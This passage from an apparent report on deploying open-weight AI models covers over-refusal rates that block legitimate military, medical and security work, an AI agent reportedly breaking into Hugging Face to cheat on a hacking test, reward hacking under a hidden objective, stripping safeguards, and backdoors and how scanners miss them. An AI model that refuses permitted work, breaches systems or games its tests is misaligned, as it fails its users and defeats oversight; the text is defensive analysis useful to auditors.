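The true rate for queries of this kind could therefore plausibly be from about 60% to 73%. That range assumes the 221 queries behave like a random sample, which is optimistic for a set written by a few veterans. Some of the published percentages are smaller than one query in 221, so the company evidently ran each query several times. Repeating the queries evens out the randomness in a model's answers but doesn't add new queries. To halve the margin of error, the veterans would have to write four times as many queries, or 884 in total.

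A 6-point margin of error makes it hard to say whether DeepSeek R1 is really better than EdgeRunner Medium. It doesn't affect the comparison with gpt-oss-120b, which is more than 60 points behind.

The share of all work that a model blocks depends on how often sensitive queries come up. Suppose they make up 2% of a military unit's daily requests, and the model refuses 97% of them and nothing else:

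0.02 × 0.97 = 0.0194, or about 1.9% of all requests.

If a unit sends 1,000 requests a day, the first model would refuse about 19 of them. DeepSeek R1, which refused 25.8% of the veterans' queries, would refuse about five. These estimates depend on the 2% share of sensitive queries, which is an invented figure. In a team that studies terrorist attacks, sensitive queries might make up 40% of the work. The first model would then refuse almost 39% of the team's requests, which could make it useless to them even if it works well for the personnel office.

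Refusals also vary in how much they disrupt work. If an analyst loses five minutes each time she has to do a task by hand, 19 refusals a day take up about an hour and a half of her unit's time, which is irritating but bearable, whereas a medic treating a casualty may not have five minutes to spare.

### Medicine, policing and financial crime

Hospitals, police forces and banks can't rely on the military refusal figures, because their sensitive questions are about other subjects. EdgeRunner tests models on combat medicine, but those tests measure whether answers are correct rather than whether the model refuses.

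A hospital toxicologist may need to know which common medicines are lethal together so that she can treat an overdose. A suicidal patient might type the same question into the hospital's public chatbot, where a refusal and the number of a crisis line would be much better than an answer. The hospital should measure refusals separately for each system and group of users, because a single average would hide both the harm to the toxicologist and the benefit to the patient.

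Test questions should include realistic attachments, because the attachments themselves can cause refusals. When a police detective asks a model to summarise threats or explain a drug dealer's slang, the offensive material is in the documents she attaches. A financial-crime team should also test the whole task, since a model might explain money laundering in general terms but refuse when an investigator pastes in a suspect's messages and asks what he is planning.

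This kind of test doesn't require a large research budget. Twenty investigators writing ten questions each would produce nearly as many as the veterans did, and a bank could run them on several models in an afternoon. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, similarly recommends that security teams audit their refusal rates, because the rate shows how much a vendor's restrictions hinder their work.

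### Refusals during the Hugging Face breach

The best-known case of refusals blocking urgent work comes from Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems. OpenAI later disclosed that the agent was its own. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agent was taking a test of hacking skills and apparently broke in to cheat on it.

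Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI models to reconstruct the agent's attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which included large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. Hugging Face says that using AI let it finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

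Other accounts support the main points. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and quotes Hugging Face as saying that they "refused a large part of that work", so they presumably did the rest. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun investigating with its own open-source models by the time the two companies' teams made contact.

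Cisco Talos retells the story as an argument for models without refusals and calls GLM-5.2 "unconstrained". Hugging Face calls it only an open-weight model and doesn't mention removing refusals. By Hugging Face's account, staff switched to a model that didn't refuse the work. The case is good evidence for having a second model ready, but it provides very little evidence about whether anyone needs to remove refusals.

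Hugging Face's account also does not make clear which safeguard interfered. It could have been a filter the vendor ran outside the model, which the vendor might relax for a customer it trusts, or a refusal trained into the model.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to vet it before an incident. This is sensible, although Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so it could switch to one far more easily than a hospital could. Hugging Face adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A vendor that can't tell investigators from attackers will block some of both, and blocking attackers is still useful.

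SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes the technology investor David Sacks, who mentioned the breach and argued that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to. Nobody appears to have verified the claim. If it is true, refusing such tasks has a drawback, but it could still have benefits.

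### Changing the model, the filters or the training

The simplest remedy is to use a different model. An organisation that replaced gpt-oss-120b with Llama 4 Scout would go from 2.9% to 54.3% on the veterans' queries without altering either model. With DeepSeek R1 it would reach 66.7%, if the organisation's rules allow a Chinese model. The replacement must also do the rest of the work well enough, which the organisation can test at the same time.

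An organisation could also keep its main model and send only the refused requests elsewhere. Cisco Talos suggests a gateway that detects a refusal and passes the request to a smaller, less restrictive model under the organisation's control. This is cheap, but it means the less restrictive model handles the most sensitive requests, including those the main model was right to refuse. The gateway should at least check who made the request before passing it on.

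Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank for 12.8% of the veterans' queries, and FitzGerald and colleagues think a vendor could fairly easily remove the filters responsible for a military customer. If every blank then became an answer, the model's answer rate would rise from 46.6% to 59.4%. The same change would not raise the rate for gpt-oss-120b, because it returned no blanks.

EdgeRunner's experience suggests that training a model on military subjects doesn't stop it refusing military questions. The company trained gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The resulting model, EdgeRunner 20B, matched or beat GPT-5 on most of the company's military tests, but it answered only 3.0% of the veterans' queries, the same as the original model. Further training can weaken refusals by accident, but an organisation can't rely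 on it to remove the particular refusals that obstruct its work.

EdgeRunner Medium did far better, at 63.7%. It was built from a different model, Mistral Small 3.2, made by the French company Mistral. FitzGerald and colleagues don't give a score for that model before EdgeRunner's training, so the improvement may come more from Mistral's choices than from that training.

### Vetted access from a closed vendor

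A vendor can also relax its restrictions for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI has done the most visible work on this in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cybersecurity defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

OpenAI has several times changed who qualifies for its cybersecurity models. According to Neowin, it made GPT-5.4-Cyber, a defensive security model, available to thousands of developers, but offered the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only as a limited preview for people who protect critical infrastructure. In August 2026 it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and divided Daybreak, its programme for security professionals, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defenders, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attack testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems.

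GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited it to a few approved customers because it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* adds that OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers within weeks.

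For a bank's security team, vetted access may be the best option. It offers a stronger model than the team could run itself, but the team has to accept that the vendor will keep watching for misuse, which is also a safeguard. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* lists extra identity checks, more monitoring and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI for requests involving high-risk behaviour. It also mentions researchers who complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue still leave defenders worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with their safeguards removed.

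The programme doesn't help toxicologists or money-laundering investigators, because their problem isn't cybersecurity. It also doesn't help an organisation that isn't allowed to send its data to a vendor, even if the vendor considers the organisation trustworthy.

Restrictions of this kind may not last. PYMNTS reported in November that OpenAI had put models with comparable cyber capabilities "on open sale" only two weeks after limiting its most capable cyber model to vetted teams. That report is half right, in that the models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are certainly powerful. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own test on recent flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

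But OpenAI also tightened the new models' default limits. It concedes that this blocks some legitimate research into vulnerabilities, and that the models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. OpenAI had sold GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers while offering the model much more widely.

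So general customers could buy the more capable model but did not have permission to use all of its capabilities. A bank that upgraded from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra would get a more capable model that helped its security team less. The bank should repeat its refusal test after every upgrade, as it would its accuracy tests.

### Whether to remove refusals on purpose

Deliberately removing a model's refusals makes it answer many more questions, but the model then performs slightly worse on other tasks and usually still refuses some questions.

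The case for doing this is strongest in the military. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that military action is inherently violent and that soldiers have to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them. A model that treats every mention of an explosive as a threat is of little use to a bomb disposal team, and a refusal at the wrong moment could get someone killed.

There is also a more general argument that the organisation using a model should decide what it refuses. The developer trained the refusals for millions of strangers, whereas a bank knows who is asking and can dismiss anyone who abuses the model. Cisco Talos similarly argues that safeguards should exist but that the organisation should control them. Criminals can already get models that don't refuse, so the refusals in the bank's copy do almost nothing to stop them.

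Those refusals offer some protection against the bank's own staff and against anyone who steals a password. Professionals can make illegitimate requests too. A police officer might ask for help with a false witness statement, or a nurse might want to rewrite a patient's record to hide a mistake. Someone reading the logs may find such a request the next day, but a refusal can stop it immediately. CBS News notes that removing a model's refusals makes it stop refusing good and bad requests alike, so the bank can't assume that only the unwanted refusals will disappear.

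FitzGerald and colleagues accept much of this. They want to remove only the behaviour that keeps soldiers from carrying out a mission, and say that many other protections can and should stay. Their examples of what safety training covers include harassment, unlawful impersonation and the disclosure of personal information. Their benchmark can't show whether EdgeRunner's reduced-refusal model meets that standard, because it measures only how often a model answers legitimate queries. An organisation would have to test for the protections it wants to keep.

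A high answer rate can mean that a model is making up answers. EdgeRunner's third set of questions, which gpt-oss-120b generated, contains many invented terms and unanswerable questions. One is about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment, without specifying which carrier. EdgeRunner's reduced-refusal model answered 76.0% of this set and almost never said that it lacked the information. The ordinary EdgeRunner 20B rarely said so either, but it refused 95.3% of the questions on safety grounds, which at least kept it from making up answers to them. Some of the 76% may be reasonable attempts at vague questions, but a soldier who acts on a confident description of equipment that doesn't exist is worse off than one who gets a refusal.

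I think the case for removing safeguards is weak for most banks and hospitals. EdgeRunner's reduced-refusal model answered 69.5% of the veterans' queries, less than three percentage points more than the unaltered DeepSeek R1, and a difference that small could easily be chance. An organisation that can choose among several models should try them before removing safeguards from one. A defence body barred from using Chinese models has a stronger case, because the best of the other unaltered open-weight models in the test, Llama 4 Scout, answered 54.3%. Even then, only the team doing the sensitive work needs the altered model.

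FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner also call removal a stopgap, because pushing the answer rate into the high nineties made the model much worse at its job. They would prefer to run the later stages of a military model's training without the examples that teach it to refuse such queries. That might suit a defence ministry with a large budget, but a hospital whose toxicologist keeps getting refusals would do better to spend an afternoon testing other models.

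## Checking a model's origin and inspecting its weights

A hospital that has tested a model knows how that particular file behaves, but it may not know where the file came from. Someone could have altered the model between the developer and the hospital. Microsoft and Nvidia put this problem first in their joint paper of October 2026. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduces that paper as a shared taxonomy of risks with evaluations and controls. Help Net Security quotes the paper's advice to "establish provenance before behavior". The order matters because people who see good test results may stop asking where a file came from.

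### Altered copies in circulation

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested models with their safeguards removed. The models responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation, according to the Financial Times report, which The Irish Times carried as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The reporters removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 themselves in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware.

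The developer of one tool for this purpose told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, and that others had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and he has an interest in making the tool look successful. Download counts include repeat and automated downloads, so the number of users could be far lower than 13 million.

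Most people who publish copies with weakened or removed safeguards probably label them, since users seek them out for their lack of refusals. Copies with a misleading label or none are more dangerous to a bank. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) warns that people can falsify documentation on open repositories and edit or remove a model's metadata. A publisher may claim to have trained a model from scratch when it is a modified copy of another. Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, too many for anyone to check by hand.

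The bank should start from the developer's own website and follow its link to the download page, because a search by name can bring up copies uploaded by strangers. It should also record the exact version it downloaded, not just "the latest version", because the developer can replace the files without changing the model's name.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common way to make one, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single parameter in gpt-oss-120b would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash.

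The developer publishes a hash of the original file. The bank computes the hash of its download, which takes a few minutes, and compares the two. If they match, the bank has the file from which the published hash was computed. An attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash so that they still match, so the bank should get the hash from somewhere else, such as the developer's own website.

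A cryptographic signature removes most of this weakness. The developer holds a private key, a number that only it knows, and publishes a matching public key. It hashes the model's files and signs the result with the private key. The bank hashes its own download and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. An attacker who controls the page can still replace the model but cannot sign the replacement without the private key.

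*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), presents signing as the foundation for tamper-proof records about a model. Nvidia already signs every model in its NGC catalogue when it publishes it, and customers verify the signature with a public certificate. If another company made the model, the signature proves only that the file is the one Nvidia published. The bank would still depend on Nvidia to have obtained the right file.

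A valid signature is also not evidence of a model's quality. A developer will sign a poisoned model if it doesn't know that its training data was poisoned, or if it poisoned the model itself. Someone who steals the developer's private key can sign any model with it until the developer notices and revokes the key.

A signature covers one exact file. Many organisations download a compressed version of a model to fit their hardware, often from a volunteer with no connection to the developer. The compressed file has a different hash, so the developer's signature doesn't apply to it. The bank can avoid this by downloading the signed original, compressing it in-house and signing the result with its own key. If it fine-tunes the model, it should sign the new file too. Its records will then link the file in production to the developer's release, with a named employee responsible for each change.

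### When a model has no signature

Help Net Security notes that many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance about where a model came from or who has modified it. A bank that accepts only signed models may therefore have to reject the one it wants. Microsoft and Nvidia allow for this by advising organisations to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk.

The risk register entry should record who accepted the risk, why, and when it will be reviewed. It should also list any weaker evidence the bank has. For example, the bank might have downloaded the file twice, a week apart and from different networks, and found the same hash. That would make a brief attack on the page or the connection less likely, but it couldn't rule out an alteration that was there from the start.

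The bank should compute a hash of the model file on the day it arrives, even if it has nothing to compare the hash with. It can then recompute the hash each time the system starts and refuse to load a file that doesn't match. This check won't detect tampering that happened before the download, but it will detect if an engineer later swaps in a reduced-refusal model without telling anyone, unless he can also change the stored hash.

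Provenance also matters because the bank can rely on other people's test results only if it can show that it has the same file they tested. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tools built with Microsoft and other partners for assessing and reducing risks in models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has built the Microsoft and Nvidia taxonomy into a public safety index. The index tests models with both harmful and legitimate requests. Its scores, like a government's evaluation of a foreign model, apply only to the copy that the testers used.

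### Files that run code

Opening a model file can be dangerous even if nobody uses the model. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a file format that can run arbitrary code when someone opens an untrusted file. According to Help Net Security, researchers at F5 Labs, the research arm of a network security company, warn that attackers have hidden malicious programs in model files. Safer formats include safetensors, which stores only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so opening the file doesn't run anything.

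A model can be unsafe even if its weights are in a safe format, because some models also come with program code that the user has to run. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) points out that attackers can tamper with either the weights or the code. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against tampered code, and Microsoft runs one on "high-visibility models" in its catalogue. F5 Labs cautions that a repository's scan doesn't guarantee safety. A bank can reasonably require a safe format, read any accompanying code, and open each new model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data.

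### Tracing a model's ancestry

When a model's documentation is missing or doubtful, its weights can reveal some of its history. Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit estimates whether two models share an origin. It first compares their architecture, meaning the size and arrangement of the network, without loading any weights. If the result is unclear, it compares the weights in five ways.

One of the five comparisons uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in a model. Training places related tokens near one another, but the exact distances differ from one training run to the next. Fine-tuning largely preserves those distances, so two models with nearly the same distances almost certainly have a common ancestor.

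The first stage classifies two models as related if their architectural specifications are identical. An identical architecture doesn't prove that anyone copied the weights, because two teams could in principle train separate models using the same published design. An auditor who needs to prove that one model descends from another should rely on the comparison of weights.

A model's ancestry can matter to a bank that has banned models from a particular country. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* describes how a model can inherit weights, training data and other components from organisations in several countries, whatever name is on the release. It gives the example of Nvidia's Nemotron family. Some Nemotron releases build on weights from Qwen, a family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, according to public documentation. A bank that approved Nemotron because it was American might not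 expect this, and might also need to check Qwen's licence.

It's harder to say what the bank should do if its Nvidia model turns out to descend from Qwen. If researchers find a flaw in Qwen, the bank needs to know that its own model could have inherited it. But descent from Qwen doesn't make a model unsafe, and Nvidia may have changed the model a great deal.

### What weights add to testing

An auditor with black-box access to a model can only send it requests and read its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the weights and the calculations inside the model. An organisation that hosts an open-weight model has white-box access, though it may not have anyone with the skills to use it.

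Since a downloaded model stays the same, the auditor can repeat a test to check whether a repair worked. Entrepreneur notes that compression, the software that runs the model, the prompts and the generation settings can still affect results, so the auditor should record them next to the model's hash. Even then, some systems give slightly different answers depending on how many requests they are processing at once.

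She can also study the model's activations, the millions of intermediate numbers it produces as it processes a request. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is about to do something unwanted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of hidden threats in AI agents, cites probes that scored above 99% at detecting when backdoored models were about to misbehave. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Some of the probes worked without any information about the trigger, but researchers had built the models for the experiment, so they had cases labelled good or bad, which a bank would not have.

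White-box access also lets the auditor search for failures systematically. She can calculate how each small change to a request would affect the answer and follow the changes that lead towards a bad one, whereas with black-box access she mostly has to guess. She can also train a copy of the model further to see whether refusals were hiding an ability that seemed absent. Casper and colleagues consider such tests necessary for judging the risks of open-weight models, because the people who download them can do the same.

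Casper also led an earlier paper on audits, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues, 2024). It argues that black-box tests can mislead because they cover only the requests the auditor thought of, and that they do little to help explain or repair a failure. It also recommends that auditors get information about how the developer trained the model, such as its data, code and internal test results, and that they disclose what access they had so that readers can judge the result.

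### An audit for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known experiment on these questions. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have an objective that its answers wouldn't readily reveal. They first trained it on text about supposed flaws in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave recipes higher scores for including chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. It also exploited flaws that were described in the text but that it hadn't been trained to exploit.

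Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found its hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send requests to the model, did not find the objective.

This supports white-box auditing, but the evidence is limited. Only one team worked without the weights, and it might have failed because it was unlucky or less skilled. The three successful teams also had the training data, which is a great advantage when the model learned its objective from documents that an auditor can search. A bank that downloads an open-weight model usually gets the weights without the data, and no team in the experiment was in that position.

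The successful methods also varied, and included studying internal states, searching the data and provoking revealing behaviour. One was to make the model write the user's side of the conversation, because it revealed more in that role than as an assistant. A bank can try this on a self-hosted model without any expertise in interpreting weights, whereas a vendor's interface may not allow it. Part of the value of self-hosting to an auditor is therefore the freedom to test the model in unusual ways.

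### Why the parameters don't explain the model

A reviewer can't read a model's weights as she would a program's source code, because each answer depends on billions of parameters and each parameter contributes to many unrelated answers. She can look up any parameter, but its value, say 0.013, means nothing without the others. She could run the whole calculation, but that is the same as asking the model a question.

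Interpretability researchers look for patterns that people can understand. One popular method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature might respond to French text or to mentions of a medicine. Researchers name a feature based on the passages that activate it, and the name may be wrong or incomplete.

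Even an accurate name doesn't reveal what a feature does. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria Paris studied models with a harmless backdoor, which made them continue English text in French or German after a trigger sequence of words. Some features separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But when the researchers switched many of these features off, the model usually changed language anyway, and switching them on rarely caused the change.

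Other features, in the part of the network that carries information from one layer to the next, did control the behaviour, and switching them off could suppress the change of language. An auditor who stopped at the first set could have detected the behaviour reliably but not fixed it, and she might have wrongly told the bank that she had found the cause. The models had only 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers knew exactly which behaviour they were looking for. Auditing a large model for an unknown fault would be much harder.

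### What unpublished training data conceals

An auditor can't tell from the weights whether a model was trained on the questions in a test. A model that does well on a medical exam may have been trained on the answers, so a hospital should write some of its own questions. The auditor also can't tell whose personal data the developer used. A model will sometimes repeat passages it memorised, which can prove that a document was in the training data, but a failure to repeat a document is very weak evidence that it wasn't.

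The data also contains the best evidence of how the developer tried to make the model safe. OpenAI, for example, removed dangerous material from the data it used to train its gpt-oss models. Casper and colleagues cite research that found one such attempt at filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, while filtering in other models greatly reduced their knowledge of biological risks. They say the results are hard to compare because model cards often leave out how much data the developer filtered.

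In its research on Chinese open-weight models, F5 Labs warns more broadly that users usually have no guarantee that the training process was sound, and that a developer may have fine-tuned the model for undisclosed reasons. It says that models from other countries have security limitations too. Developers also keep data secret for commercial and legal reasons, so non-disclosure isn't evidence of bad intent. However, an auditor who finds nothing wrong still can't rule out flaws in the training process or an undisclosed purpose behind the fine-tuning.

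### Why backdoors survive ordinary tests

A backdoored model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. In 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a small open-weight model from Alibaba, using cheap and widely available resources. When the model ran as a coding assistant and the trigger appeared, it output a project's credentials. Help Net Security quotes the researchers' view that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a model. The demonstration seems hard to dismiss, although ProjectDiscovery sells security tools and gains from alarming its readers.

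Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe described a different attack, BadEngram, which targets a built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they learned. In a controlled experiment, the attackers had to change only about 0.02% of the model's parameters. A small change is less likely to affect the model's ordinary work, so a bank's accuracy tests would probably not reveal it. However, any change would alter the file's hash, so checking an honest developer's signature would reveal changes made after signing.

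Testing more requests at random won't find a trigger either. Suppose the trigger is a phrase of three tokens and the model's vocabulary contains 50,000. The number of possible phrases is:

50,000³ = 125,000,000,000,000, or 125 trillion.

An auditor who tried a thousand phrases a second would take almost 4,000 years to try them all, so she needs a way to narrow the search.

### Scanners for backdoors

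Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that narrows the search by exploiting three habits of the backdoored models it studied:

- They tend to repeat fragments of the data that someone used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
- Their attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a request affect the next word, focuses on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the request. Their answers also become much less varied.
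- They often respond to an incomplete or misspelt trigger, so the auditor doesn't have to guess it exactly.

The scanner first prompts the model with the special markers that usually separate turns in a conversation, which makes it more likely to repeat memorised text. It then picks out suspicious phrases, tests each one for the three habits and ranks the possible triggers. Users can run the scanner without knowing what the backdoor does, but they need the model's files, so it can't be used by customers whose vendor keeps those files private.

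Microsoft describes the scanner as effective, with a low rate of false alarms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On six models with a less predictable backdoor, which made them write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most cases but not all.

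Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear 13 in a row about one time in 18, because 0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055. If backdoors are uncommon, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a bank scans 1,000 models, of which 10 have a backdoor, and the true false-alarm rate is 5%. The scanner would flag about 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 50 of the 990 clean ones. Only around 15% of its alarms would be real, so an alarm should lead to an investigation before anyone accuses the developer.

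A clean result is more informative under the same assumptions. Before the scan, the chance that a given model has a backdoor is 1%. After a clean scan, it is:

(0.01 × 0.122) ÷ (0.01 × 0.122 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

Here 0.122 is the scanner's miss rate (5 of 41 models), and 0.95 is the share of clean models it passes. The 1% and the false-alarm rate are invented. The calculation also assumes that real attackers plant the same sort of backdoor as Microsoft did. An attacker who has read Microsoft's research would probably plant a different one, and the scan would then reduce the risk by less.

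*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a backdoored model reliably repeats its poisoned data. The model's trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. The model generated 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, which wouldn't have set off the backdoor.

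The researchers tested a single backdoor, using a version of the scanner's first step rather than the whole scanner. Still, the result fits Microsoft's warning that its method works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss others. A trigger that is a tone or a topic has no exact phrase to recover.

Another limit is that Microsoft tested the scanner only on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. gpt-oss-120b is about eight times the size of the largest of these, and Kimi K3 is about 200 times the size. The scanner may work just as well on larger models, and on models with the kind of memory that BadEngram targets, but a bank that relies on it for either should ask for evidence.

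### Reading a trigger from the weights

Microsoft's scanner has to run the suspect model, but *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found that this isn't always necessary. The method calculates a statistic from a fine-tuned model's weights and uses it to pick the word fragment in the vocabulary that most likely belongs to a trigger. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. Khilar fixed the rule before designing the test triggers, which makes it less likely that the rule was fitted to them.

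The two models in that test were each more than 300 times smaller than gpt-oss-120b. Khilar also tried to defeat his own method by training eight models with a penalty for leaving the trace it looks for. The trace survived somewhere in all eight, but a different fragment scored higher overall, so the method picked the wrong fragment. Khilar explains why this happens but doesn't claim to have fixed it. Attackers can learn what to avoid from a published detection rule, so a perfect score against ordinary backdoors is weak evidence that the method would catch an attacker who knows the rule.

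### A theorem on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would escape any practical test. In their scenario, a customer pays a dishonest outside company to train a classifier, such as one that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to be able to change any decision later by slightly changing the application.

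For an auditor who can only test outputs, the proof builds on digital signatures like those that developers use to sign files. The company adds a hidden step to the classifier that checks whether an input contains a valid signature. If it does, the classifier reverses its decision. Only the company has the private key, so nobody else can produce an input that sets off the backdoor. Let f be the honest classifier and g the backdoored one. For every auditing method that runs in a reasonable time:

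Probability that the auditor finds an input x with f(x) ≠ g(x) ≤ a negligible amount.

"Negligible" here means that as the key gets longer, the probability shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length. The result applies to any classifier, and it holds even if the auditor can test the honest classifier alongside the backdoored one. It assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which nearly all cryptographers believe.

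An auditor who can read the weights might notice the extra step, so the paper gives a separate proof for white-box access. This proof covers a much narrower group of models, simple networks in which some parameters are set at random and never trained. The dishonest company replaces those random numbers with others that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Even an auditor with the complete network and all its training data can't tell the replacements from ordinary random numbers in a reasonable time, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers think.

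The white-box proof doesn't extend to modern language models, whose parameters also start out random but are then trained. The backdoors that researchers have planted in language models also leave traces, as Microsoft's and Khilar's results show. A scanner can still catch careless attackers, but the theorem rules out a general guarantee from output tests alone, however many the auditor runs.

The theorem matters most when the developer is dishonest. A valid signature doesn't help in that case, so the bank has to rely on its opinion of the developer and on limits on what the model can do. For example, a model without access to credentials can't leak them, even if it has a backdoor.

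### What an auditor can write

After these checks, an auditor can make several definite statements about a model, as long as each one stays close to the evidence.

| Evidence | A supportable statement | An overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| A valid signature | The file is identical to the one the developer signed. | The model is safe. |
| A matching hash but no signature | The file matches the hash on the developer's website. Its integrity remains an open risk. | The developer has verified the file. |
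| A safe format and a clean malware scan | Opening the weights doesn't run code, and the scanner found no known malware. | The model contains nothing malicious. |
| A comparison of weights | The model very probably descends from the named original. | The model has the original's safeguards. |
| A clean backdoor scan | The named scanner found no likely trigger. | The model has no backdoor. |
| A study of internal states | A probe detected the tested behaviour at the stated rate. | The auditor knows why the model makes its decisions. |

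The audit report should identify the file by its hash and state what access the auditor had. It should also give the version of each scanner and the size of the largest model in its published tests. If Microsoft's scanner finds nothing in gpt-oss-120b, for example, a careful auditor would report a clean scan but give it limited weight, because the published tests stop at 14 billion parameters. Managers may find this unsatisfying, but they will know which risk they are accepting.

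A bank that tells its supervisor "We have full access to the weights" is saying that it can inspect the model, which doesn't mean that it has done so or that it understands the model. The auditor should record which inspections someone carried out, on what date and on which file, because her findings stop applying as soon as the bank fine-tunes the model.

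## What fine-tuning does to refusals

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own discharge letters may find that the new model refuses fewer harmful requests than the original, even though the letters contain nothing harmful. After training, some models comply with many more harmful requests, others comply with only a few more, and some refuse more. Nobody can yet predict which of these a particular training run will produce, so the hospital has to test the model after training.

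Researchers have known about the problem since 2023, when Qi and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of Llama 2 gave harmful responses more often after Qi and colleagues trained them on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with answers (recounted in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025). Other researchers later found the same effect after training a model on school maths problems.

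### Why harmless training weakens refusals

The examples in a fine-tuning set almost always show the model doing what the user asks. A hospital might supply thousands of sets of notes, each followed by a finished letter, and no example in which the model declines. Training adjusts the weights to make replies like these more likely. Since the model uses the same weights for every request, an adjustment that makes it more likely to write letters can also make it more likely to answer other requests, including ones it would previously have refused.

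Researchers can see some of this in the model's activations. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, identified the directions in a Llama 3.1 model's activations that go with refusing, and tracked them during fine-tuning. Harmful requests activated those directions less and less, and the directions themselves shifted. Asif and Amiri also measured how much of the training acted on refusal:

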